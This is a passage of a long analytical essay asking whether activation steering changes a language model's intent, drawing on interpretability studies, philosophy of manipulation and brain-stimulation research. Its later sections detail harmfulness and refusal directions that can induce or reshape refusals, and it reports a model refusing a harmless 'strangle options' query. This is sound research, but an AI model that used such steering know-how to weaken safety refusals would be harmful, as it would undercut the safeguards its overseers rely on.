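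The sceptic can add that the distribution does not belong to any one speaker. A base model can continue the diary of a miser or of a saint. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe a common view of such a model as a simulator of many characters, with no identity of its own. On this view, any wants belong to the characters in the text. Post-training makes this point less clear-cut. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that instruction-tuned models' predictions had three to four times less entropy on replies the models had written as the assistant than on text from other sources. The sceptic still need not call this narrower distribution a self.

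Internal representations do not settle the question either. When a Claude model computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, but nobody would say that the model wanted 21. The sceptic can likewise regard the planned "fight" as an intermediate result in producing a line of verse.

This argument is strong against the idea that wanting is something added to the computation, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the output probabilities are all there is to know. Two networks with identical probabilities could respond differently to the same edit of their internal states. The hypothesis that the model had planned "fight" predicts that editing the planned word in its states can change earlier words in the line. The sceptic can accept that hypothesis and call the plan part of the computation, which is all the definition requires.

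Dennett has the best reply to the sceptic about goals. Nobody can list the model's probabilities for every possible conversation, but assuming that GPT-4 is trying to make the user say "banana" predicts how it will reply to mentions of bananas, apples and monkeys. The sceptic may call this assumption a convenient shorthand. Dennett would answer that talk of human desires is a shorthand of the same kind. Their remaining disagreement would be about the word "want", since they expect the same behaviour from the model.

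The sceptic's case is strongest against endorsed states. A model's statement that it meant a word is more text drawn from the same kind of distribution. It is evidence about an earlier state only if changing that state would also change the statement.

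## Does changing internal states change intent? The argument and its objections

Even a sceptic about wanting can accept that a planned rhyme is part of the model's computation. This is enough to start an argument that steering changes a model's intent and a mask does not:

1. If a model has an intent, internal states upstream of the logits realise it.
2. Steering edits states of this kind.
3. The model uses the edited state as it would use one it had formed itself.
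4. So steering changes the model's intent, while logit-level control leaves it in place.

"Intent" here means a plan or a goal, two of the four senses of "wanting to say something". If it meant a propensity, the conclusion that changing internal states changes intent would be trivial, since steering is designed to change what the model is likely to write.

States "realise" an intent if the intent could not have been different unless some of those states had been different too. Half of the conclusion, that masking doesn't change intent, follows from this definition. A mask acts after the model has computed its states for the current step, so it cannot change anything that those states realise. Someone who thinks that steering never changes intent can therefore still agree that masking doesn't. The other half, that steering can change intent, needs all three premises.

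Suppose a model is about to pan a film, and an operator raises the valence stored at "was" from −1 to 1. By premise 1, the model's intent to pan the film, if it has one, is in its internal states. By premise 2, the valence at "was" is one of those states. By premise 3, the attention head that later promotes "recommend" or "avoid" responds to the edited value as it would to a 1 produced by a favourable prompt.

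### Whose intent it is, and where the model stores it

One objection to premise 1 is that the intent belongs to a character and not to the model. It rests on the view that a language model simulates many characters. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace this view to the writer Janus in 2022 and to later work by Murray Shanahan. On this view, post-training selects one character, the Assistant, but the model has no special tie to it.

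Suppose the model writes a scene in which a miser refuses a loan. Only the miser has an intention, which is to keep his money. If adding a steering vector to the network's activations makes the miser generous, the network has not given up an aim, just as a novelist who lets a villain relent has not given up a villainous aim.

A defender of the argument can accept all this. The miser's refusal appears in the text only because something in the network produces his lines, so the network's states realise his intent, whoever that intent belongs to. The defender would then conclude that steering changes the intent of the character the model is writing. For a user who only ever talks to the Assistant, this is nearly the same as saying that steering changes the model's intent.

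Asvin G. and Lindsey also doubt that the simulator view fits post-trained models. They suggest that post-training moves a model from simulating the Assistant towards "enaction", in which the model treats the character's words as its own actions. Their evidence is that chat models predict their own text with lower entropy than text by other models. To check whether this depends on the Assistant character, they told five models to play a pirate or a scientist, and each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. They also gave Llama 3.1 70B eight personas in turn. Entropy was lowest when the same persona wrote and read the text, especially when that persona was the default Assistant.

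The effect seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, OLMo 3 32B showed almost no difference between its own text and other models' text. After training on example answers, it showed a difference only in the Assistant's turn, and after training on preferences, it showed one outside that turn too.

These models treat the Assistant differently from other characters. However, low entropy indicates confidence, and an actor is also most confident in a well-practised role. Asvin G. and Lindsey themselves think familiarity contributes to the effect. The case for enaction is therefore suggestive at best, but the first reply to the simulator objection does not depend on it.

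Another objection to premise 1 is that an intent belongs to a whole conversation. If the user asked for a savage review three messages ago, the aim of panning the film seems to lie in the exchange rather than in a vector at "was". But earlier messages can affect the next word only through the cached states, so they can contribute to the model's intent only through those states. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude from edits to the cache that Llama stores its choice of topic at the positions of the user's message. This supports premise 1 but makes premise 2 harder to satisfy, because an edit at "was" leaves the stored request intact, and later heads can still read it.

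Appealing to the cache does not answer a more radical version of the objection. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, explains that on Donald Davidson's view of mental content, a being that springs into existence fully formed has no thoughts at first, however closely it resembles a thinker. If that is right, two models with identical states could differ in intent because they reached those states by different routes, and premise 1 is false. Mele calls the view controversial. A defender of the argument can add that the two models would respond identically to the same later inputs, so their different histories might bear on whose intent it is but could not change the intent's effects.

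### A variable close to the output

A model may go through several stages between having a goal and producing a word. If its goal is to pan a film, it might plan a harsh sentence, then assign the next adjective a negative valence, and only then give "awful" a high logit. Editing the valence would change an internal state and produce "good", but it would leave the goal and the plan unchanged, just as a logit mask would.

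Some vectors do seem to act late. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that, in two chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering the persona acted at the point where the model expresses a refusal, not where it forms one.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports a similar problem with *function vectors*, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task, such as translating words into Spanish. Shih and colleagues kept the task fixed but changed which output label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the vector's effect did not reverse with it, and part of it stayed tied to the same literal label. If the vector had carried only an instruction to give the correct answer, its effect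 would have moved to the new label.

One reply is that intentions also come at several levels. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, distinguishes distal intentions from proximal ones, which are closer in time to the act. A traveller may intend for months to go to Paris but buy the train ticket only when a chance comes up. Changing the traveller's mind about one train changes an intention, even if the wish to see Paris remains. Similarly, a vector that changes a planned adjective changes a plan. This reply defends the premise but weakens the conclusion, because the model may keep its broader goal and return to the criticism a few words later.

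The objection also counts only against particular vectors, not steering in general. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced a planned rhyme, the word before it changed too, so the edit affected something earlier than the rhyming word's logit. Premise 2 is safest as a claim about some edits, and a researcher who relies on it has to show that it holds for their edit.

### A new state or an outside push

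Critics of premise 3 think that a steering vector may change a model's output without changing its intent, even if the vector acts on the right variable. Similarly, a passenger who grabs the steering wheel turns the car without changing where the driver wants to go.

Shih and colleagues propose that an edit changes the model's state only if a later computation uses the new value according to what that value means. By this standard, a model whose valence at "was" has been edited to positive should advise the collector of terrible films against the film.

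The size of working vectors is evidence for the outside push. Shih and colleagues gave models prompts with examples of a task, once with the correct answers and once with the answers shuffled among the examples. They measured how far apart the two prompts left the model's state at the final token, then compared this natural difference with the length of a function vector that worked:

| Model and task | Median natural difference | Length of the vector | Ratio |
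|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, present to past tense | 2.74 | 210.80 | 77 |
| Llama, English to Spanish | 0.78 | 20.22 | 26 |

Shrinking the vectors to the natural size removed almost all of their effect. The vectors that worked therefore moved the model much further than the correct examples did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vectors recreate a state the model forms itself.

But an edit's size does not determine how the model uses it. A task that a model learns from examples may leave traces at many positions and layers, so a single edit may have to be large to substitute for all of them. Shih and colleagues acknowledge this possibility because they tested only one task, one layer and one position in each model. They also describe a different kind of edit, in models trained to write out intermediate steps, that later computation did use as a state. Premise 3 therefore holds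 for some edits, but a vector's success does not show whether the premise holds for it.

A defender of premise 3 can also question the steering-wheel comparison. A prompt comes from outside the model too, and in Bigelow and colleagues' account, examples in the prompt and steering both add to the log-odds of the same concept. If reading a persuasive review can change a model's intent, an edit with the same influence on everything that follows should also count as changing it. The critic therefore has to show that the model uses an edited state differently from one produced by a prompt, not just that the edit came from outside.

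### Forced words and later intent

The contrast in step 4 also has a problem, because a forced word becomes part of the model's input. After a forced "good", the model may start to plan a favourable review. Logit-level control would then have changed the model's intent, but one step later.

The defender can answer that, at the step where the operator intervenes, only steering, not a mask, can change the model's intent. From the next step on, the forced word influences the model as any other text would. Similarly, speakers given an opening line by someone else may come to believe it, but they do so by responding to it.

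A forced word may also carry a sign that the model would not have chosen it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy H of a model's next-token prediction, appended a token from a chosen rank of that prediction, and measured the entropy H′ at the following step. If S is the token's surprise, −log P, then approximately

(H′ − H) / H = a (S − H) / H + β

The constant a is positive, so a token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next. The constant β is close to zero for ordinary web text and strongly negative in the chat format.

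In the film example, H is 1.03. "Awful" has a surprise of 0.60, which is below H, while a forced "good" has a surprise of 2.60, two and a half times H. If the operator steers the valence instead, the model gives "good" a probability of 0.55, so its surprise is also 0.60. By this measure, only the forced word is unexpected. This difference disappears if the operator forces a word that was already likely. The difference also does not show that the steered model has a new aim, since a push that acts before the prediction would make "good" unsurprising too.

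Step 4 therefore holds only in a narrower form. Some steering edits can change a plan or goal directly, while logit-level control can do so only through the words it puts into the text.

### A different intent and an intent of one's own

People often confuse whether a steered model has a different intent with whether that intent is its own. Philosophers have examined the second question using stories about manipulated agents, and these stories show that the two questions can have different answers.

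*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) adapts one such story from Mele. Beth has worked for years to become kind, while Chuck has worked to rid himself of any reservations about cruelty. One night, a team of psychologists erases Beth's values and replaces them with Chuck's. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour George, finds on reflection that it fits all her values, and kills him. Both sides of the debate assume that Beth intends to kill George, but they disagree about whether she acts freely and is responsible for the killing.

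Harry Frankfurt's account implies that she is. In 1971 he distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire for coffee, from second-order desires about which first-order desire should lead to action. People act of their own free will when they act on the desire they want to act on and were free to act on another instead. In later work, which Mele quotes, Frankfurt added that the desire must be "relatively well integrated" with the rest of the person's psychology to be genuinely theirs. He held that how the person acquired the desire makes no difference. Beth is wholeheartedly behind her desire, and it fits her other values.

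Mele thinks that this is the wrong verdict and that history matters. On his view, people are not responsible for an act if four things are true:

- Their long-standing values ruled out even a desire to act in this way.
- They were responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which they did not consent, radically changed the values.
- The new values leave them either unable to act otherwise or able to do so only because of values that the manipulation produced.

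It follows that two people with the same psychology at a given moment can differ in responsibility.

Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody controls the character they start out with. If that lack of control prevented people from acting freely, nobody could ever begin to do so. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* likewise argues that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility. A reviewer of Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that Frankfurt could also say a manipulated person does not really identify with the new desire, though the reviewer doubts that Frankfurt would want to say this.

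Researchers could investigate whether a steered model meets Frankfurt's requirement of integration. If a vector makes a model mention coffee in a letter of condolence, the new aim clashes with everything else the model is doing in the letter. A vector for patience might fit in well. Mele's requirement concerns how the model's states arose, so studying the states alone cannot show whether the model meets it.

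However, Mele's four conditions do not clearly rule out that a steered model's intent is its own. They apply only to agents who were responsible for their earlier values, and a model's earlier values came from training. Mele also does not require agents to have a past. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values, and says that if such a being is possible, she could be responsible for her first action.

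Anyone who regards steered aims as foreign and trained aims as the model's own has to say what the difference is. One possible difference is that an operator can switch steering off, but a developer could build the same vector permanently into a layer as an added constant. The training method need not differ either, since Sinii and colleagues found their steering vectors by reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train weights.

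These stories cannot support premise 3 because they assume it. The psychologists give Beth values that interact with her memories and her view of George as her own values would. The critics question whether a steering vector does anything similar.

### Stimulating the brain

Neurosurgeons can intervene in a real mind, though far more crudely than Beth's psychologists. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues applied electric current to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating sites in the right inferior parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. On the left side, the current made them intend to move their lips and talk. When the current was stronger, they believed they had moved, although recordings showed no activity in their muscles.

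Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward, had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied it. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes one patient who flexed his wrist, fingers and elbow and told the surgeons that he had felt nothing.

Where an intervention acts in the brain can thus determine whether a person reports an intention, and defenders of the argument expect the location of an edit to matter in a model too. The parietal result resembles what they expect from steering, while the premotor result resembles a forced word or a vector that acts close to the output.

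Stimulating a third site has an effect that resembles the outside push. Yong recounts that in 1991 Itzhak Fried stimulated the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare self-initiated movements. Patients felt an urge to move that seemed irrepressible and beyond their own will, and a stronger current made them move. Desmurget's parietal patients, by contrast, used words such as "will" and "wanting to" without prompting. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* takes this difference as a hint that the parietal intention arises further upstream, but notes that researchers disagree about which of these areas is key to voluntary action.

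The premotor result has more than one explanation. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, suggest that patients may have missed their movements because they had no intention to compare them with. Alternatively, the current may have disrupted the area that makes the comparison. To make sure patients had an intention, Fornia and colleagues asked them to keep turning a handle and report whether the movement was going well. Premotor stimulation stopped the hand, but in eight of nine trials the patients reported that the movement was going well. When stimulation of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, stopped the hand, they noticed every time. An intervention can therefore make people misreport an action by disrupting their monitoring of it. A steered model's claim that it meant a word could be wrong for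 a similar reason.

The comparison has two limits. The parietal patients wanted to move but did not, so their induced intention never guided an action. That intention would not count as a plan under the definition used for models, which requires the state to help cause what follows. A steered model does produce the words, but nobody knows whether it has anything like the patients' feeling of wanting to act.

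A model's words are also both its actions and its reports about those actions. Desmurget and colleagues could check what patients said against their muscle activity. A vector that makes a model talk about coffee might also make it say that it meant to, so that claim would not be independent evidence of intent. Every word the model writes also becomes part of its input, while the premotor patients were unaware of movements they had just made.

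Even in people, it remains an open question whether an induced intention is the person's own. *Free will debates* points out that Desmurget and colleagues did not test whether patients could tell such an intention from one of their own.

### What each side predicts

Defenders and critics of the argument expect different results from three kinds of test. The first changes something the edited state should interact with, such as the reader's taste in films, and checks whether later computation responds correctly. The second asks the model whether it meant what it said. The third ends the intervention and checks whether the model returns to its original answer.

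| Test | If steering changed the intent | If steering only pushed the output | If a mask or prefill left the intent in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later computation | The reply adapts to the situation as it would with an intent the model had formed itself | The vector favours the same words in every situation | The original intent still shapes the reply, alongside the forced word |
| Self-report | The model says that it meant the words | The model disowns the words or cannot explain them | The model disowns the forced word |
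| Recovery | The model continues in the new direction | The model returns to its original answer | The model returns to its original answer |

Critics who stress re-entry expect a different result in the last column. If the forced word has given the model a new intent, the model's later output will build on the word, describe it as intended and stay consistent with it.

The contrast is clearest in later computation, because a fixed adjustment cannot adapt to a situation nobody anticipated. In a self-report test, the vector can directly make the answer "yes" more likely, so researchers have to check whether the report changes with the model's internal state before it answers or only with the vector's direct effect on the answer.

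Tests of whether a model recovers after steering also need a comparison. Once an operator has steered a model into praising a film, the praise stays in the context after the steering ends, and even an unsteered model might continue it. A researcher can give the same text to an unsteered copy and see whether it returns to criticism sooner. If it does, the steered model kept praising the film partly because steering had altered its cached states.

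## Tests of whether later computation uses the edited state

If steering has given a model a new state, later layers and positions should use that state as they would one the model had formed itself. Testing this requires knowing in advance what the model should do with each state. Nobody can say how a valence of 1 should affect the next twenty words of a film review, so Shih and colleagues trained models on a puzzle in which each combination of state and move has exactly one correct result.

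### A puzzle with a hidden bit

The puzzle has eight states. In one version, they multiply like the quaternion units 1, i, j and k and their negatives, with rules such as i × i = j × j = −1, i × j = k and j × i = −k. A walk starts at 1, and each move multiplies the current state from the left by i, j, −i or −j. The new state's symbol (1, i, j or k) depends only on the number of moves of each kind, but its sign also depends on their order. For example, j followed by i leads to k, but i followed by j leads to −k. The sign is the *hidden bit*, which a solver can find only by following the walk. The other version uses the eight symmetries of a square, where the hidden bit obeys a slightly different rule.

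Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, on about 11,300 examples of up to six moves each. The model saw arbitrary letters instead of quaternions and had to write down the state after every move, then the final state. They trained a second copy on the same sequences of moves with only the final state as its target, and left a third copy untrained on the puzzle.

They then gave the fully trained model a correct record of the walk so far and edited the residual stream at the token for the current sign, at layer 12. If μ(s) is the average residual stream at this token in state s, and s′ is the same state with the opposite sign, the edit is

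h′ = h + Π(μ(s′) − μ(s))

Here Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies along 16 of the 3,584 directions. The researchers had found these 16 by comparing states with opposite signs. The printed text stayed the same.

Suppose the record ends at j and the next move is i. Without the edit, the model should write k. If the edit has changed the stored state to −j and the model uses that state, it should write −k, even though the text still implies k.

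The model's next sign agreed with the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the square version. Agreement was about 2% when Shih and colleagues made the edit along 16 random directions, or along 16 directions at right angles to the chosen ones, because the model continued from the original state. Replacing the whole vector with the average for the opposite sign worked no better than editing only along the chosen directions. One direction was enough for the full effect in the quaternion version, and two were enough in the square version. Shih and colleagues call this small part of the residual stream a *register*.

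The two comparison copies show that a state can contain information that the model does not use. All three copies' states contained the sign at the edited token, because the token itself gives the sign. But after the edit, the untrained copy and the copy trained only on final answers agreed with the edited state no more often than chance, about 50%. Only the copy that had learned to write out each state used the edited value. Results were similar in another model, Mistral-7B, where agreement was 93% and 94% after full training and between 44% and 54% in the comparison copies.

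### A changed state or a changed answer

These figures could still have a simpler explanation. The edit might push the model towards a minus sign whatever the next move is, which would often give the right result.

The *move-swap* control tests for this by keeping the edited state and changing the move. From −j, the move i leads to i × (−j) = −k, but the move j leads to j × (−j) = 1. The same edit should therefore produce a minus sign after i and a plus sign after j. For pairs of moves that call for opposite signs, Shih and colleagues measured how often the model gave the correct sign for the actual move and subtracted how often it gave the correct sign for the other move. An edit that pushed the model toward the same sign whatever the move would score zero on average. The edits scored 0.57 in the quaternion version and 0.68 in the square version.

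Alternatively, the edit might supply a finished answer. The prompt lists all the moves at the start, so the model may already have worked out the next state by the time it writes the current one. Copying a state from another run could then copy that run's next answer too. To test this, Shih and colleagues ran a *conflicting-continuation* control, taking the edited value from a single run that had reached the desired state but whose next move required the opposite sign. If the edit carried an answer, the model would give the other run's sign. It did so in only 20% of cases in the quaternion version and 10% in the square version, and otherwise gave the correct sign for the move in its own prompt. With Mistral, the gaps on both controls were between 0.84 and 0.89.

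Neither control rules out the possibility that the edit makes the model reverse whatever sign it would otherwise have given. In both versions of the puzzle, flipping the sign before a move always flips the sign after it. For example, i × (−j) is the opposite of i × j. A general instruction to reverse the next sign would therefore pass every test so far. This is hardly a rival explanation, because reversing the sign of later products is all that a minus sign does in the puzzle. But it does mean that the edited state only has to affect later computation in a very simple way. A valence that has to combine with a reader's tastes, a plot and a tone would be a harder case.

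Shih and colleagues also examined how the edit reaches the next answer. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next sign, removed 94% of the effect. In the square version, no single connection accounted for more than 24%, but blocking four together removed about 69%. The later position thus reads the edited value from the earlier one, much as the head in the film example reads the valence at "was".

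In a further test, the model wrote the record of the walk itself, and Shih and colleagues kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit. They had decided beforehand that a version would pass if the next sign matched the edited state in at least 70% of cases. The square version passed at 90%, and the quaternion version failed at 66%. The final answer matched the edited walk in 85% of cases for the square version and 72% for the quaternion version. By then the first altered sign is part of the text, so the final-answer matches may come partly from re-entry.

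There is good evidence that, for this kind of edit, later computation uses the edited value as a state. But this required a developer to train the model to write out its states, and the researchers knew which state to look for. Most steering vectors are made for models without this training and for behaviours where researchers don't know which state to look for.

### Function vectors and the natural state

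Function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads during a task, are a useful comparison because they steer models successfully. Shih and colleagues first built one for the quaternion puzzle. On new examples, it produced the intended next sign 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the register edit. But the function vector was about 2.2 times as long as the register edit, its cosine similarity with that edit was only 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay along the register's 16 directions. These measurements don't rule out the possibility that later layers convert the function vector into the value the register would hold.

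Ordinary tasks have no known rule for updating a state, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction for them. If a function vector works by recreating the state the model naturally has during a task, then inserting that natural state should work too. They tested this on the two tasks from the comparison of vector sizes (forming the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B).

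Each prompt again contained ten examples with either correct or shuffled answers, followed by a word for the model to convert. The researchers ran the model on the shuffled prompt, edited the state at its final token, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the final token's state with the one from the prompt with correct answers, at the chosen layer and every layer above it. With these replacements, the model preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts in each task. The table gives the effect of each edit as a fraction of the reference effect.

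| Edit at the final token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at all later layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Natural state at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, full length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
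| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

When Shih and colleagues inserted the natural state at one layer, it had almost no effect, but the function vector worked well at the same site. The vector therefore can't work by recreating the natural state there. The vectors' lengths, 77 and 26 times the natural difference in the two models, also support this conclusion.

The model may still have a state for the task even though the natural state failed, because that state may be spread over many positions and layers. The edit also changed only the final token's state, so later layers could still use the ten shuffled examples in the cache. Replacing the final token's state at every later layer would avoid these problems, which may be why it works so well.

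In Llama, the effect depended on using the right direction, since none of the other vectors of the same length had nearly as large an effect. In Qwen, the vector for translating into Spanish helped the model form the past tense slightly more than the past-tense vector did. The effect of a large vector at this point in Qwen therefore seems to have little to do with the past tense in particular. These results do not establish a general difference between the two models, because the task, layer and strength also differed.

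### Removing the vector and swapping the labels

Even a large, unnatural edit could lead later layers to form a normal representation of the task that no longer depends on the added vector. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a function vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. The subtraction did not remove anything that the layers in between had computed from the vector. If those layers had already formed an independent representation of the task, the effect should have survived.

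This test covered 14 vectors from four word tasks, seven in each model. In every case, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at about layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama, or later. So both models kept depending on the added vector through most of their layers. No one has run the same test on the register edit, so the comparison with it is incomplete. Reversing an edit to the sign before layer 22, where later positions read it, might also remove its effect.

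In the relabelling experiment, the vector's effect did not follow the labels when Shih and colleagues reversed which of them stood for the right answer. To put this in numbers, let g₀ be the vector's effect on the log-probability of label 0 relative to label 1 under the first assignment, and g₁ the same effect after the reversal. Shih and colleagues divided these effects into two parts:

S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2

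T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

S is the part that follows the meaning of the labels, and T is the part that stays with the same label regardless of its meaning. A vector that promoted the correct answer would have a positive S and a T near zero. For example, if the vector raised label 0 by 1 when that label was correct and lowered it by 1 when that label was wrong, S would be 1 and T would be 0.

S, the part that responded to meaning, went slightly in the wrong direction in both models, at −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama. T was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the labels in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. S was even more negative in the cases that the models solved under both assignments, so confusion about the labels does not explain the result.

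Shih and colleagues distinguish three effects an edit might have. It might change the output directly, as a bias does, change how later layers behave, which they call *downstream control*, or change a state that later computation uses according to its meaning. The register edit has the third effect. The evidence on function vectors supports downstream control but not the third effect. In a supplementary test, adding function vectors after the last layer had almost no effect, which suggests that they do more than change the output directly. The researchers do not rely on that test because one of its numerical checks narrowly failed.

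The main comparison used one task and one layer for each model, chosen because steering worked well there. The results therefore show that a vector can succeed without recreating the natural state, but not that most vectors work this way. They do not cover vectors for personas, refusals or opinions.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusals allow a related test in ordinary chat models, although nobody knows the full rule by which the models compute them. A vector might make a chat model refuse a harmless request by making it judge the request harmful, or by promoting a refusal without changing that judgement. Because the reply is the same in both cases, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a situation where the two effects would produce different replies.

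They built two vectors, each by subtracting one average residual-stream state from another. The *harmfulness direction* is the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the user's request. The *refusal direction* is the difference between refused and accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Between these two points are a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's.

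Even without steering, some language models seem able to represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. Llama 3 declined to help when a user asked, "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", perhaps because of the word "strangle", which here refers to an ordinary trading strategy. At the end of such requests, the model's states were closer to those for other harmless requests, but by the end of the prompt they were closer to those for requests that it refused. All three models in the study, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, showed this pattern.

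The harmfulness direction and the refusal direction could each make the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94% of cases at its best layer, and the refusal direction in 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a judgement of harm contributes to refusal but is not always enough to cause it. The two directions were geometrically dissimilar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

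To tell a changed judgement from a changed response, Zhao and colleagues added a question after the request:

"Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'."

This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. A model that classifies the request as harmful should now answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, while a model that has only a tendency to refuse should answer "No". For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the correct answer is "No".

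When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, many answers changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, the models generally kept answering "No", as they had without steering. This alone doesn't show that the refusal direction had any effect. But reversing its sign tended to produce "Certainly", so it does affect which word the model gives.

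The added question plays the same role as the next move in the puzzle. The harmfulness direction makes a model more likely to refuse a request when the question is absent and more likely to say "Certainly" when it is present. Both replies fit a judgement that the request is harmful. A fixed bias towards words of refusal could not produce both effects, but it could explain the refusal direction's effects in both settings.

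Zhao and colleagues applied the two directions at different positions, which might explain part of the difference in their effects. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole prompt, including the final formatting tokens. But the refusal direction's failure to work on the request itself also fits their account, since a vector that changed the model's judgement of a request should work there.

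They also tested the role of position by building harmful-minus-harmless vectors from several points in the prompt and applying all of them to the same tokens. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the vector from the end of the request was the most effective at changing "No" to "Certainly", so the result is less likely to depend only on where they added the vectors. They had to word the question differently for different models because some answered the original request instead. The effect may therefore be less reliable than results with the best wording suggest.

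Comparing the vectors for different kinds of harm also suggests that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A representation of what is wrong with a request would have to differ between a threat and a fraud, but a model can refuse both in the same way.

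### The same distinction in other models

Later studies support the separation between harmfulness and refusal, but they give less consistent evidence that a harmfulness direction changes a model's judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the inverted-question test on two newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B and, at first, 23% in Llama 3.1 8B.

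The Llama result failed a stricter test, in which Reblitz-Richardson gave all the vectors the same length and added a random direction for comparison. The harmfulness direction then pushed Llama towards "safe" rather than "harmful", but too weakly to change any answers. The paper's causal claim therefore rests on Qwen alone. The failure shows that an effect on judgement can depend on the model and on the length of the vector, but it does not refute the findings of Zhao and colleagues on the older Llama 3. The function vectors also depended on length, and worked only at lengths far outside the natural range.

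In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. A vector built from harmful requests at a middle layer may therefore also contain much of the refusal direction. If that vector makes the model refuse, a researcher cannot tell from the refusal whether the harmfulness or the refusal component caused it.

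Chua and colleagues treat the separation between the harm and refusal directions as a weakness and train models to remove it. On harmful requests, their method rewards states that point along both directions, so that recognising harm should lead more reliably to a refusal. The two directions became much more closely aligned in the layers they trained. Training therefore partly determines how strongly a model's response depends on its judgement of harm, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

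Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment measured this dependence in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It used 42 pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral outcomes. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal state from one request to the other. This part consisted of 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions related to moral content. Reblitz-Richardson then measured the change along two directions, one that tracks whether the model is about to refuse and one that tracks whether it is about to give a favourable moral judgement. The table shows the effect of copying each part as a fraction of the effect of copying the whole state.

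| Moral directions copied | Effect on judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As Reblitz-Richardson copied more moral content, the model's judgement changed more, but its tendency to refuse stopped increasing after three directions. Copying the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as any of the larger sets. Refusal in OLMo-3 thus seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement uses more of what the model represents. The uncertainty is large because there were only 42 pairs. The 95% interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero.

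In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral content at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harmfulness direction alone reproduced only 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal and judgement in this model appear to use much the same moral content. Editing moral content could therefore change a judgement in OLMo-3 but leave the response largely unchanged, while in Llama it would probably change both. The evidence for Qwen2.5 7B was too weak to show which pattern it follows. These figures describe the models' internal states, not the text they went on to write.

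The form of a response can also change while the decision stays the same. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal directions from 11 categories of request. The directions differed geometrically, but steering along any of them changed the refusal rate by similar amounts. The effects differed mainly in how the models refused.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on prompts about the model itself that it already refused. When a direction that separates harmful from normal requests was added, the model still refused, but its wording changed. Words associated with harmful content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions.

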